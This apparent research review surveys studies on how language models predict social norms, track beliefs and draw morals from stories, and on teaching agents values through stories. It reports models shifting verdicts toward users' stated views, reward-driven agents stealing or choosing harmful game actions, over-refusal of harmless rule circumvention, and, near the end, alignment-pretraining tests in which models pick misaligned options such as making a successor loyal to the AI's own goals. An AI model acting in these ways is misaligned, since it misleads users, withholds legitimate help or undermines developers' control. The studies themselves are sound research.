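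Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used a finer scale. They combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and chewing gum, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church, to make 555 scenarios. In a 2023 survey, 555 Americans (the matching number is a coincidence) had each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

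GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89 per cent of the variance in the averages, meaning that they accounted for most of the difference between what Americans accept and what they frown on. It missed the average by 0.68 points on a typical scenario, and none of the 555 participants came as close with their own ratings. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, while the model could use decimals. When the researchers rounded its answers, two participants did better. They then repeated the test with three newer models:

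| Model | Average miss, in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5's estimates explained 91 per cent of the variance, slightly more than GPT-4.5's, but were further off on average. GPT-5 was better at predicting which scenarios people prefer, but worse at predicting the exact number they would choose. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates explained 82 per cent of the variance and often repeated a few values, such as 7.85.

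Some of the errors were large. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while people rated it 7.72. This error seems specific to GPT-4.5, since the other three models came within 1.2 points of the human rating. More models misjudged reading in church. People rated it 6.43, GPT-4.5 rated it 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 was even further off. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models may have interpreted it as reading a novel. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies too low. Mumbling is normally a bad way to talk, but it is fairly considerate in a cinema.

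When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to do the same. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, where 0 would mean the errors were unrelated.

### Did the models really know more than the people?

The obvious objection is that the tasks differed, because the models had to predict the average whereas the participants gave their own view.

Suppose ten people rate how acceptable it is to talk on the phone on a bus. Five don't mind it and answer 7, and five find it rude and answer 3, so the average is 5 and each person is 2 points away from it. A model that answers 5 has no error and scores better than all ten, even though they may know that opinion is divided and would also have answered 5 if asked to guess the average.

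Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but reply that people who rate how appropriate a behaviour is are mostly reporting what they take the shared standard to be, so their ratings are also estimates. This seems reasonable for fighting at a job interview, but less so where people know that they disagree. In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, Häggström (2025) thought the test favoured people because their own answers define what counts as correct. The bus example shows that it also favours the models.

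A model has some advantage at this task because of how it learns. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* treats language models as aggregators of the views of the many people who contributed to their training text. The more often those people endorse a statement in the text, the more likely a model should be to accept it. If so, a model's answer is more like a survey result than one respondent's opinion.

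A fair comparison gives people the same task as the models, which the researchers did in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*. They asked 320 people to estimate the American norms for the same 555 scenarios and compared them with six models. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, treating a behaviour as simply right or wrong, even though they were asked to estimate an average. The difference in tasks therefore can't explain all of the models' lead.

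In the follow-up, averaging many people's guesses made them far more accurate, because one person's mistake tends to cancel another's, but averaging several models' guesses helped very little. The earlier study's figures for kissing at the movies show why. People rated it 4.57, and all four models overestimated it, with guesses from 6.11 to 7.53. Averaging those guesses gives 6.95, which is still 2.38 points too high. Combining people's and models' guesses worked substantially better than using either alone, since the two make different mistakes. In practice, asking a second model to check the first model's sense of what is appropriate may not catch many mistakes, even if the models come from different companies.

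A norm in Bicchieri's sense depends partly on what people think others expect, so even a perfect estimate of average opinion does not fully capture it.

### Ninety societies

All of this concerned the United States. Rao and colleagues had already used a benchmark called NormAd to test models on etiquette from 75 countries, and other researchers had compared models with surveys of broad cultural values. They found that accuracy varied by culture, and that naming the country in the prompt didn't guarantee a good answer.

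Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) made the most thorough comparison in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

The models did well within a single society, where their estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 (1 would be a perfect match). They did much worse at predicting how societies differ. The differences they predicted were less than half as large as the real ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave one scenario the same rating in all 90 places. They were also poor at identifying which societies are stricter about a given behaviour, with an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33.

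Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. The models predicted fairly well where people object to kissing and flirting, but barely predicted where they object to talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that people write more openly about differences in what they find vulgar. If that is right, the models are weakest on the customs that people rarely write down, which are the ones newcomers most need help with.

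Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the four models could reproduce the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were close to the ones they gave for the United States. These were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so the models seem to default to their own picture of America.

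The survey's participants were not a representative sample, and about 70 per cent were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about students, its accuracy barely improved. The researchers can't say whether the models lack the knowledge or just fail to express it in numbers.

They also tested whether the models knew how norms had changed, by comparing the new survey with one from the early 2000s in 26 societies. Headphones have become much more acceptable since then, which is an easy case, so the researchers also reported results without them. With headphones excluded, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right for 45 to 50 per cent of scenarios, no better than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro got it right for 62 per cent. This supports the concern that models have trouble with norms that shift over time, although these changes happened before the models'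 training ended.

### Who would say something?

An agent can know that people disapprove of an action without knowing how those people will respond. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected 450 norm violations from everyday American life, such as wearing a friend's underwear. They asked 871 people and six models how family and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would react.

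People expected a lot of restraint, especially from strangers. They thought close friends and family would do nothing in 22 per cent of cases, acquaintances in 38 per cent and strangers in 60 per cent. They expected close friends and family to confront the offender 35 per cent of the time, but strangers only 8 per cent, presumably because a stranger who confronts someone about their underwear is also breaking a norm.

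The models expected far more gossip and confrontation than people did. Some, including the leading commercial ones, recognised that strangers often do nothing, but predictions still got worse as the relationship became more distant. When Rai and colleagues asked what observers *should* do, the models moved from gossip towards confronting the person directly, while people continued to prefer restraint. The study compares models with people's expectations, not with real reactions, and people may overestimate how often others punish, in which case the models are even further from reality.

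An agent that overestimates how much people punish may follow rules nobody enforces. If it advises people, it may also convince them that their neighbours are harsher than they really are.

Small changes in a scenario can also affect people and models differently. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took moral dilemmas and added details known to sway people, such as an emotional appeal or a relationship between the characters. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, but the details that had the most influence on them differed from those that most influenced people. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemma did not necessarily agree with them on the altered version.

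Written scenarios are easier for models in one respect, because the writer has already picked out what matters. EgoNormia, a 2025 benchmark, instead used frames from first-person video with multiple-choice questions about what to do, and concluded that models were bad at this. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), by the philosopher Seth Lazar, disputes that conclusion. His lab found many questions in the dataset with more than one defensible answer. The lab has since labelled 190 video clips of its own, and asks models to write an analysis of each one instead of choosing from a list.

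### Does the answer stay the same?

If a model knows what people approve of, its verdict shouldn't depend on how someone presents the case. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48,000 simulated conversations. In each, a user describes a dilemma, gives one reason for acting and one against, and asks what to do. The researchers then varied details that shouldn't affect the model's verdict.

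Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The second reason tended to have more influence, but this effect was significant only when the user gave the reasons in separate messages. Giving the reasons one at a time instead of together changed the recommendation in 10 to 24 per cent of cases. Remarks about the weather had no effect.

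When users began by saying what they thought they should do, GPT-5.4 Pro and two Gemini models shifted their answers towards that view, by up to 6.5 per cent of the scale on average, and adjusted their reasons to fit. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

These figures probably exaggerate how unstable models are on ordinary norms. Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, so a small change to the prompt can change the verdict. Order also affects people's moral judgements. Nobody has shown that swapping two sentences would change a model's judgement about an ordinary norm, such as not shouting in church.

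Developers can train a model to be less sensitive to the order of options, but this doesn't necessarily improve its judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned by rewarding its own moral arguments. On highly ambiguous dilemmas, the share of verdicts that flipped with the order of the options fell from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent. But when the researchers presented a conflict from each side in turn, the model still sided with whoever was telling the story 44 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent before training. Similarly, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), superficial edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, while retelling the case from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent. An agent that hears about a dispute only through one party's complaint could therefore blame the wrong person.

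### Knowing and doing

Lazar is more optimistic than most of this evidence might suggest. He thinks the best models probably reason about moral questions better than the typical person, and that the problem of getting them to analyse a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

Part of Lazar's case comes from *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), which asked models to list the morally relevant facts in 1,000 short cases. Adding irrelevant material, such as a long chat transcript, hardly changed their lists. This fits Tennant and colleagues' finding about the weather, although an unchanged list can still be wrong. He acknowledges that the test may be too easy.

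He also relies on *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which revisited a benchmark called MoReBench. Philosophers had written marking guides for its dilemmas, and the best models' essays scored only 60 to 70 per cent. Lazar and his colleagues pointed out that no philosopher had taken the same test. When they had the models write marking guides too, scores rose to as much as 89 per cent. So some of the earlier failures came from how the researchers set the task.

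Lazar is less confident that models' judgements cohere across cases. His lab wrote sets of seven statements, each clearly more worth choosing than the last, and had models choose between each statement and the same alternatives. A coherent model should pick the better statements more often. The best models did this 70 to 80 per cent of the time. He also says that his lab has mostly studied whether models recognise reasons, rather than whether they are disposed to act on them.

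One of its experiments looks at how models behave when users ask for help getting around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect, while xAI's Grok tended to help in either case. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing the two kinds of rule. Lazar blames the way developers train models to behave, not a lack of ability. If he is right, a model can treat good and bad rules alike even when it can tell them apart.

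Häggström argues more generally that knowing a norm differs from being inclined to follow it. He quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with the examinations of imperial China, which promoted candidates who wrote convincing essays about Confucian ethics. The essays showed that a candidate knew what the examiners wanted to hear, but a candidate could pass and still take bribes as an official. Similarly, predicting the average ratings of 555 scenarios shows that a model knows what people approve of, but not that it will act on that knowledge.

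The questions also concern norms that people have written about for years. A high score doesn't show that a model would infer an unfamiliar rule from how a group treats offenders, or that it would take the same lesson from a story as people do. To test whether a model can learn new rules, experimenters have to put it in a group whose rules it could not have read about. They also have to give it something to gain by breaking those rules if they want to find out whether it will follow them.

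## Do models draw the same lessons from stories as people?

Two readers of Aesop's fable about the ant and the grasshopper may draw opposite lessons, one that hard work pays off and the other that those with resources should share. They can agree on everything that happens in the fable, and on what each insect wants and knows, but disagree about who broke a norm. The first reader thinks the grasshopper broke one by singing all summer instead of storing food, and sees the ant's refusal to feed him as the sanction. The second thinks the ant broke one by letting a neighbour starve, and nobody in the story punishes him for it. In a real group, the first reader might turn away a hungry neighbour who hadn't worked, while the second would feed him. A model could therefore follow a plot perfectly and still learn a norm that the people around it reject.

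### What there is to understand in a story

*NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) uses literary theory to list four things a reader has to work out: what happens and to whom, the order in which the reader finds out, the narrator's viewpoint and style, and the situation in which someone tells the story, including why. It divides these into fifty tasks and notes how far readers should agree on each. A question about a character's name has one right answer, and most readers will describe the relationship between two characters similarly. But a character's motives, the moral and the teller's purpose depend partly on who is reading, so a model's answers about these should be compared with a range of human answers.

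Hamilton and colleagues then searched 78 existing benchmarks for tests of these tasks. Half had no available data, and only ten closely fitted a task on the list. They estimate that existing benchmarks cover 27 per cent of the tasks well. Most of the benchmarks deal with story content and assume a single correct answer, and very few deal with events, viewpoint or how a story builds suspense. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) recommends measuring separate features of a narrative separately, instead of giving one general score for quality. The fable is an example of why this is useful, since even a perfect score on its events would not show which lesson a model took from it.

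### What the characters know and want

Readers usually need to know what a character believed before they can judge her. Someone who walks off with a friend's umbrella has made a mistake, rather than stolen it, if she thought it was her own. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others know, want and feel "theory of mind", and they often test it with false-belief stories like the one about the biscuits that are moved to another cupboard.

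Language models began to do well on such stories around 2023. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Kosinski had an assistant write forty new ones, so that models could not have memorised them. He found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the stories could make the slightly older GPT-3.5 fail. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, because she can't see inside, believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, and the model failed to recognise that her belief would change.

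de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated this with newer models, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. They wrote fresh stories for each of Ullman's alterations, since the published ones may have entered the training data. The models were almost perfect on the classic stories and solved most of the altered ones, but every model scored zero on one alteration. In an example of it, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look for the flower on the chest, and called the story "a classic false belief task". But the flower had been lying on top of the chest, not inside it, so anyone who pictures the room would expect Adu to notice that it had gone.

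Claude did better on the altered stories when it could reason at length before answering. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels the box "nike shoes" himself, and then reads the label. Without lengthy reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability. They used only a couple of stories per alteration, so their results show that models can still mistake an altered story for the familiar one, but not how often they do.

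Smaller models are much weaker. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave false-belief stories to 41 models with public weights. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. The best model answered 74.5 per cent correctly, and people answered 82.7 per cent correctly. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and the largest models tested had only about 32 billion parameters, so the leading models could score higher.

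A model may also predict correctly what someone believes and then fail to act on the prediction, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested this by having models create beliefs instead of answering questions about them. To make a character think that an object is still in the cupboard, for example, a model has to let her see it there, send her out of the room, and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of 600 such tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants, although its success varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. Both people and models succeeded more often at giving characters true beliefs than false ones.

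Norms also require people to know what others know. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested this with a game in which two players must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one plays a chef and the other a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herb" and "time". If both know each other's jobs, "herb" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the chef knows the other's job, they should settle on "spade". If neither knows the other's job, only "time" makes sense.

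Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing with a copy of itself, chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations. It struggled in the third unless it was prompted to think about what its partner knew. Most of the other 13 models, all smaller, succeeded only 20 to 30 per cent of the time when just one player knew the other's job. A common mistake was to treat one player's private knowledge as if both players had it. An agent that made this mistake with a story would expect its neighbours to follow a rule they had never heard.

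Researchers have also studied how models track beliefs internally. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues used the internal activity of two small models to read a character's belief and the object's true location separately. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found components that track whether a representation still matches the current state of the world. These components are not specific to minds, because a photograph taken before the object moved is out of date in the same way as a belief. The researchers leave open whether the models also have something specific to beliefs. For learning norms, reliable tracking matters more than whether the mechanism is specific to beliefs, and the leading models now mostly track beliefs reliably, at least in short stories.

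### Fables with one correct moral

Fables often come with a stated moral, so they are a convenient test of whether a model can find a story's lesson. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) collected 709 fables, mostly from the Western tradition, and had models choose each one's moral from five options. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone out of a wolf's throat and asks for the reward he promised. The wolf replies that she should be grateful to have got her head out of his mouth. The correct moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked", and one of the wrong options is that desperation can turn foes into allies.

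Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct moral 84.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 84.0 per cent, while three small models scored between 28 and 47 per cent. For nearly all the models, the most common mistake was to pick a moral that fitted only the start of the fable. These scores are out of date because developers have since released much stronger models. However, Marcuzzo and colleagues also tried variations that revealed problems with the test, and a better model would not remove them.

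The researchers first made small changes to the fables, such as swapping one animal for another, adding adjectives, or putting an empty remark like "It is what it is" at the beginning or end. With all these changes combined, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent. The empty remarks lowered accuracy the most, because the models sometimes chose a moral that matched the remark rather than the fable.

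The researchers also replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options". GPT-4o chose this option only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise picked one of the wrong morals. In a separate true-or-false test, it had rejected about a fifth of the wrong morals it picked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rejected 38 per cent of those it picked. So a model may choose a moral because the format requires one, even if it would call that moral false when asked directly.

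In a preliminary test, the researchers paired each moral with its opposite and asked which was right. Five models picked the accepted moral 90 to 94 per cent of the time without seeing the fable. Most morals are sensible advice and many are proverbs, so a model can score well without the story by using the knowledge of common norms that models showed when predicting Americans' ratings. To test whether a model learns from a story, researchers would need a story whose lesson the model would not already predict.

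A test that accepts only one moral can penalise a model for reflecting the range of readers' answers. Suppose that 60 of 100 readers of the ant and the grasshopper say that hard work pays off, 40 say that people should share, and the answer key contains only the first moral. A model that always gives that moral scores 100 per cent, although 40 readers chose the other one, while a model that gives each moral as often as the readers do scores only 60 per cent. The key can also go out of date. Marcuzzo and colleagues had to replace some of the original morals because they reflected values that people no longer hold.

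Human judges scored morals that three models wrote in their own words, giving them averages of 3.7 to 3.8 out of 5 for how well they fitted the fables. The scores varied widely and correlated only weakly with how closely a moral's meaning matched the original moral. This weak correlation would be expected if a fable can have several good morals.

### The norm behind an action

A story is less ambiguous if it shows both what someone should do and what they should not. Moral Stories, a dataset that Emelin and colleagues published in 2021, pairs two actions in the same situation, one that follows a norm and one that breaks it. For example, someone who finds a wallet might hand it in or keep the cash. A similar version of Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper would include both an ant who shares and an ant who refuses, so the reader would know that the story was about sharing rather than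 work.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, used 1,000 of these stories to test how well a model could state the norm behind the actions. Another language model rated from 0 to 1 how well each answer matched the norm in the dataset. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 0.80 without special training. The researchers then trained it on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, using scenes in which someone is about to act, follows the norm or breaks it. This raised its score to 0.83. But showing the original model three examples raised its score to 0.85, so it seems to have had most of the ability already.

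The trained model did much worse at stating norms specific to a particular culture. It scored 0.59 and 0.60 on two collections of everyday requests for advice, where the relevant norm is often unspoken. For example, the answer to a question about sunscreen may need to mention what clothing is acceptable locally. The tasks differ in more than culture, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the scores fit Eriksson and colleagues' finding that models are more accurate about common norms than about how norms differ between societies.

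### Lessons in fourteen languages

Wu and Piper compared models' morals with those written by a range of readers, so they did not have to assume that each story had a single correct moral. They took the Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people fluent in the relevant language read each of the resulting 196 texts and wrote down the story's central lesson, producing 588 morals. The researchers discarded and replaced about 12 per cent of the answers because they looked AI-written. Including the discarded answers did not change the main results.

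Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the same task. Wu and Piper first measured how close the morals were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Who wrote the morals | Similarity to a person's moral in the same language | Similarity to each other across languages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.68 |

On average, morals from either of these models were closer to people's morals than people's morals were to each other. Wu and Piper suggest that the models produce morals near the centre of the range of human answers. This resembles the models' success at predicting the average American's ratings, where an answer near the middle is also closer to the average than most individuals' ratings are.

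The models' morals also varied much less from one language to another than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's morals included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. Prompting in the local language did not bring either model close to the human level of variety.

The morals people drew from the stories showed hardly any cultural differences, so there were few for the models to erase. Morals by two people who shared a language were only 0.011 more similar than morals by two people who didn't, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. (An appendix gives slightly different figures, but the gap is just as small.) After adjustment for length and other factors, GPT-4o's morals were 0.22 more similar across languages than people's were, a difference twenty times as large. The variety missing from the models is therefore mostly ordinary disagreement between individuals, which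 is nearly as great within a language as between languages.

The comparison is also between one model and many people. A single person who wrote all 14 morals for a story would probably repeat herself too. Wu and Piper asked the models for one moral at a time, so their results don't show whether a model could list the different lessons readers might draw or estimate how common each one is.

Wu and Piper then had people choose between pairs of morals for five of the stories, collecting about 2,100 choices. Participants strongly preferred morals written for the story they had just read, and slightly preferred those by people from their own country and language. They also preferred GPT-4o's morals to the human ones, even those from their own culture. This preference may partly reflect more polished wording, since participants sometimes chose a moral that belonged to a different story.

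The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini sort the morals by which of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values they expressed. The models' morals expressed widely shared values such as security and benevolence more often than people's did, and power and pleasure less often. GPT-4o classified 36 per cent of the human morals as expressing none of the ten values, compared with 3 per cent of the models' morals. Gemini assigned at least one value to nearly every moral, but it too assigned fewer values to the human ones.

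Some of the human answers were observations about life rather than norms. After reading the summary of a Korean novel, one person wrote "Fate takes strange paths" and another "Fate always finds you", while GPT-4o wrote about self-sacrifice and love. The instructions probably explain part of this difference. Wu and Piper told the models to reflect values that were "important and widely accepted" in the reader's culture, but asked the people only for the central lesson. A model that follows this instruction will favour common values even if it could produce others.

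The materials may also have hidden some cultural differences. A plot summary leaves out most of what guides a reader's sympathies in a novel. Translation can remove details that matter locally, although Wu and Piper found that it had no significant effect on how much readers agreed. With one novel per country and three readers per text, the study could easily have missed small differences. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison with them.

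Giving the most common lesson can help an agent cooperate. The agent needs to know which lesson the other members of its group drew, and if it has to guess, the most common one is the best guess. That guess will be wrong in a group with an unusual reading, such as a village where everyone tells the fable of the ant and the grasshopper to shame the ant. An agent that could produce only the common lesson would then confidently follow the wrong norm.

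### Why someone tells the story

Listeners can often tell from the circumstances which lesson a speaker intends. A parent telling the fable to a child who hasn't done her homework probably intends a different lesson from someone telling it at a food bank's fundraising dinner.

In *Social Story Frames*, Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) studied how well models use this kind of context. They collected 6,140 stories from Reddit, along with summaries of the conversation around each story and of its community's purpose and values. Suppose somebody on a forum about cheap home projects writes about coming home to find their garden destroyed. Readers may infer that the writer is upset and wants sympathy, guess at what happened to the garden, and expect a question about rebuilding it on a budget. Mire and colleagues defined ten kinds of inference like these, including the teller's purpose, the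 readers' judgement of the characters, and the story's moral.

GPT-4o wrote the inferences, and the researchers trained a much smaller model to imitate it. American adults then read the stories in context and rated how likely it was that many readers in that community would respond in the way described. They rated at least 94 per cent of each model's inferences as plausible, and at least 78 per cent as somewhat or very likely. When the researchers trained versions of the small model without context, the inferences differed more from GPT-4o's, and leaving out the conversation increased the difference more than leaving out the description of the community.

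These ratings are encouraging, but the test was easy to pass. Both lessons of the ant and the grasshopper are plausible, so a model could pass by offering either one, even in a community where nearly everyone drew the other. The raters also did not have to belong to the communities. Like the models, they had to predict how members would react, and both could make the same mistakes about an unfamiliar group.

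## Teaching agents values through stories

A model that can predict which lesson a community will draw from a story won't necessarily act on that lesson. Since 2016, researchers have also tried to change agents' behavior with stories. At first they worked with small agents in simple games. Developers now train large language models on documents and fiction about AI systems that behave well.

### Fetching medicine without stealing it

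Suppose someone sends a robot to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. If the robot earns a reward only for speed, it will learn to rob the pharmacy. The example comes from *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Georgia Tech's announcement of Quixote, a system by the computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison. A programmer could add a penalty for robbery, but nobody can list every wrong way to run an errand. Quixote instead rewards the robot for doing what people do in stories about the errand, such as waiting in line and paying.

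In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) pay people online to write short stories about the same activity. One person might write "He paid the pharmacist" and another "John handed over the money", so a program groups sentences with similar meanings into events. It discards sentences that fit no group and works out which events usually come before others. The result is a plot graph, a map of the ways the activity normally goes. The program then arranges the possible plots as a tree, in which each path from the root to the tip of a branch is one acceptable way to do the activity.

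Next, the program matches the events to actions the agent can take, by comparing the sentences with a short label for each action. The agent learns by trial and error, earning a reward whenever it moves on to the next event in the tree. It has to keep track of its place in the tree, or it could keep walking in and out of the pharmacy and collect a reward each time it entered. Storytellers leave out obvious steps, such as crossing the street, so the agent learns those on its own.

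In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl tried this in a small simulated town. The town had no queue, and they wrote the 213 stories themselves to keep control of the test. Each story event was worth 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that included it, so an event in 80 per cent of the stories earned 8 points. The agent lost a point for anything else.

After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic for an examination, withdrew money from the bank, asked for the strong medicine, paid and went home. Examinations failed a quarter of the time. If the first one failed, the agent tried the doctor's office, and if that failed too, it bought a weaker medicine that needed no prescription. In 74 of 108 comparisons, people who watched replays found this agent more humanlike than one rewarded only for bringing medicine home, and in 20 they found it less humanlike.

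The researchers then deleted single events from the tree, as if the program had failed to match them to an action. The agent usually still behaved acceptably, but when they deleted withdrawing money, or buying either medicine, it went back to stealing. Buying takes one more step than stealing, and without the reward that step only lost the agent a point. The agent had learned that paying earned points, not that theft was wrong. Quixote's tree recorded what people usually do but not what others think of someone who does something else, which is the information that sanctions provide.

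Later researchers needed less preparation. In *Story Shaping* (2023), ChatGPT wrote stories to guide agents through games it knew little about. Some stories mentioned objects that weren't in the game, but people who compared the agents still tended to prefer the ones trained with the stories.

### Goofus and Gallant

A learner also has to know which characters to copy. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) made this easy in *Learning Norms from Stories* by using *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip about two boys in everyday situations, in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the boys' names with pronouns, and trained several programs to tell which sentences described good behaviour.

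The best program, based on the language model BERT, labelled 91 per cent of unseen sentences correctly, up from 61 per cent before it was trained on the comic. Twenty people scored 82 per cent. The program may have outscored them because it was trained on nearly 700 examples of what this comic presents as good behaviour, not because it understood manners better.

Frazier and colleagues also tested their classifier on plots from a 1920s handbook for writers and on summaries of science-fiction films and shows. Without further training, it scored 74 and 65 per cent. The reported precision and recall imply that about 74 per cent of the handbook sentences and 63 per cent of the science-fiction ones had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done about as well. The classifier did catch some of the rarer cases that such a program would miss. With some labelled examples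 from each new source, its scores rose to 84 and 87 per cent. It classified each sentence separately, so it couldn't use context such as whether a character who takes an umbrella owns it.

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), the same group used the classifier to influence an agent's actions. The agent played three short text games, in which the player reads a description of a scene and types an action. It combined its own estimate of each action's usefulness with the classifier's rating of how proper the action was. The resulting agents still completed their tasks, and people judged that their behaviour followed norms more closely.

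### Games that pay for bad behaviour

Text games are convenient for this research because a classifier can judge the description of each action. Many also award points for things like theft, so experimenters can see whether an agent gives up points to behave well.

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated 25 text adventures to record which actions were good or bad, how seriously, and whether they affected the player or someone else. Agents that pursued only the score took many of the bad actions. The researchers added an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on everyday moral judgements, which lowered the value of any action it classified as wrong. The agents behaved better and scored about as well as before. But they completed only a small part of each game, so they may not have reached the points where good behaviour would have reduced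 their scores most.

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes, which a language model labelled for harm, deception and the pursuit of power. Agents trained to maximise their score earned more points and behaved worse. Language-model agents told to act morally did less harm but generally earned fewer points. Some methods improved behaviour with only a modest loss of points.

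These agents are long out of date. Today's language models already know common American norms well, so they have little to learn from a comic strip about good manners. It is still unclear whether they behave well when behaving badly would help them reach a goal, and developers have returned to stories partly to address this problem.

### What models read about AI

Leibo and colleagues' theory implies that an agent acts by predicting what someone like it would do. A language model playing an AI assistant would then draw on the descriptions of AI systems in its training data, including fiction, where many AI systems deceive people or resist being switched off. If the theory is right, writing about misbehaving AI could make AI systems more likely to misbehave.

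Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch that differed mainly in their training data about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems in difficult situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included news articles, research papers, passages of science fiction and summaries of film plots.

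The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers called choices like the second misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended. They had written synthetic documents to match only some of the questions.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
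|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training a model on text about well-behaved AI made much more difference than leaving the subject out. The benefit persisted after further training as a chat assistant. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one after the chat training. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because of the expense, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

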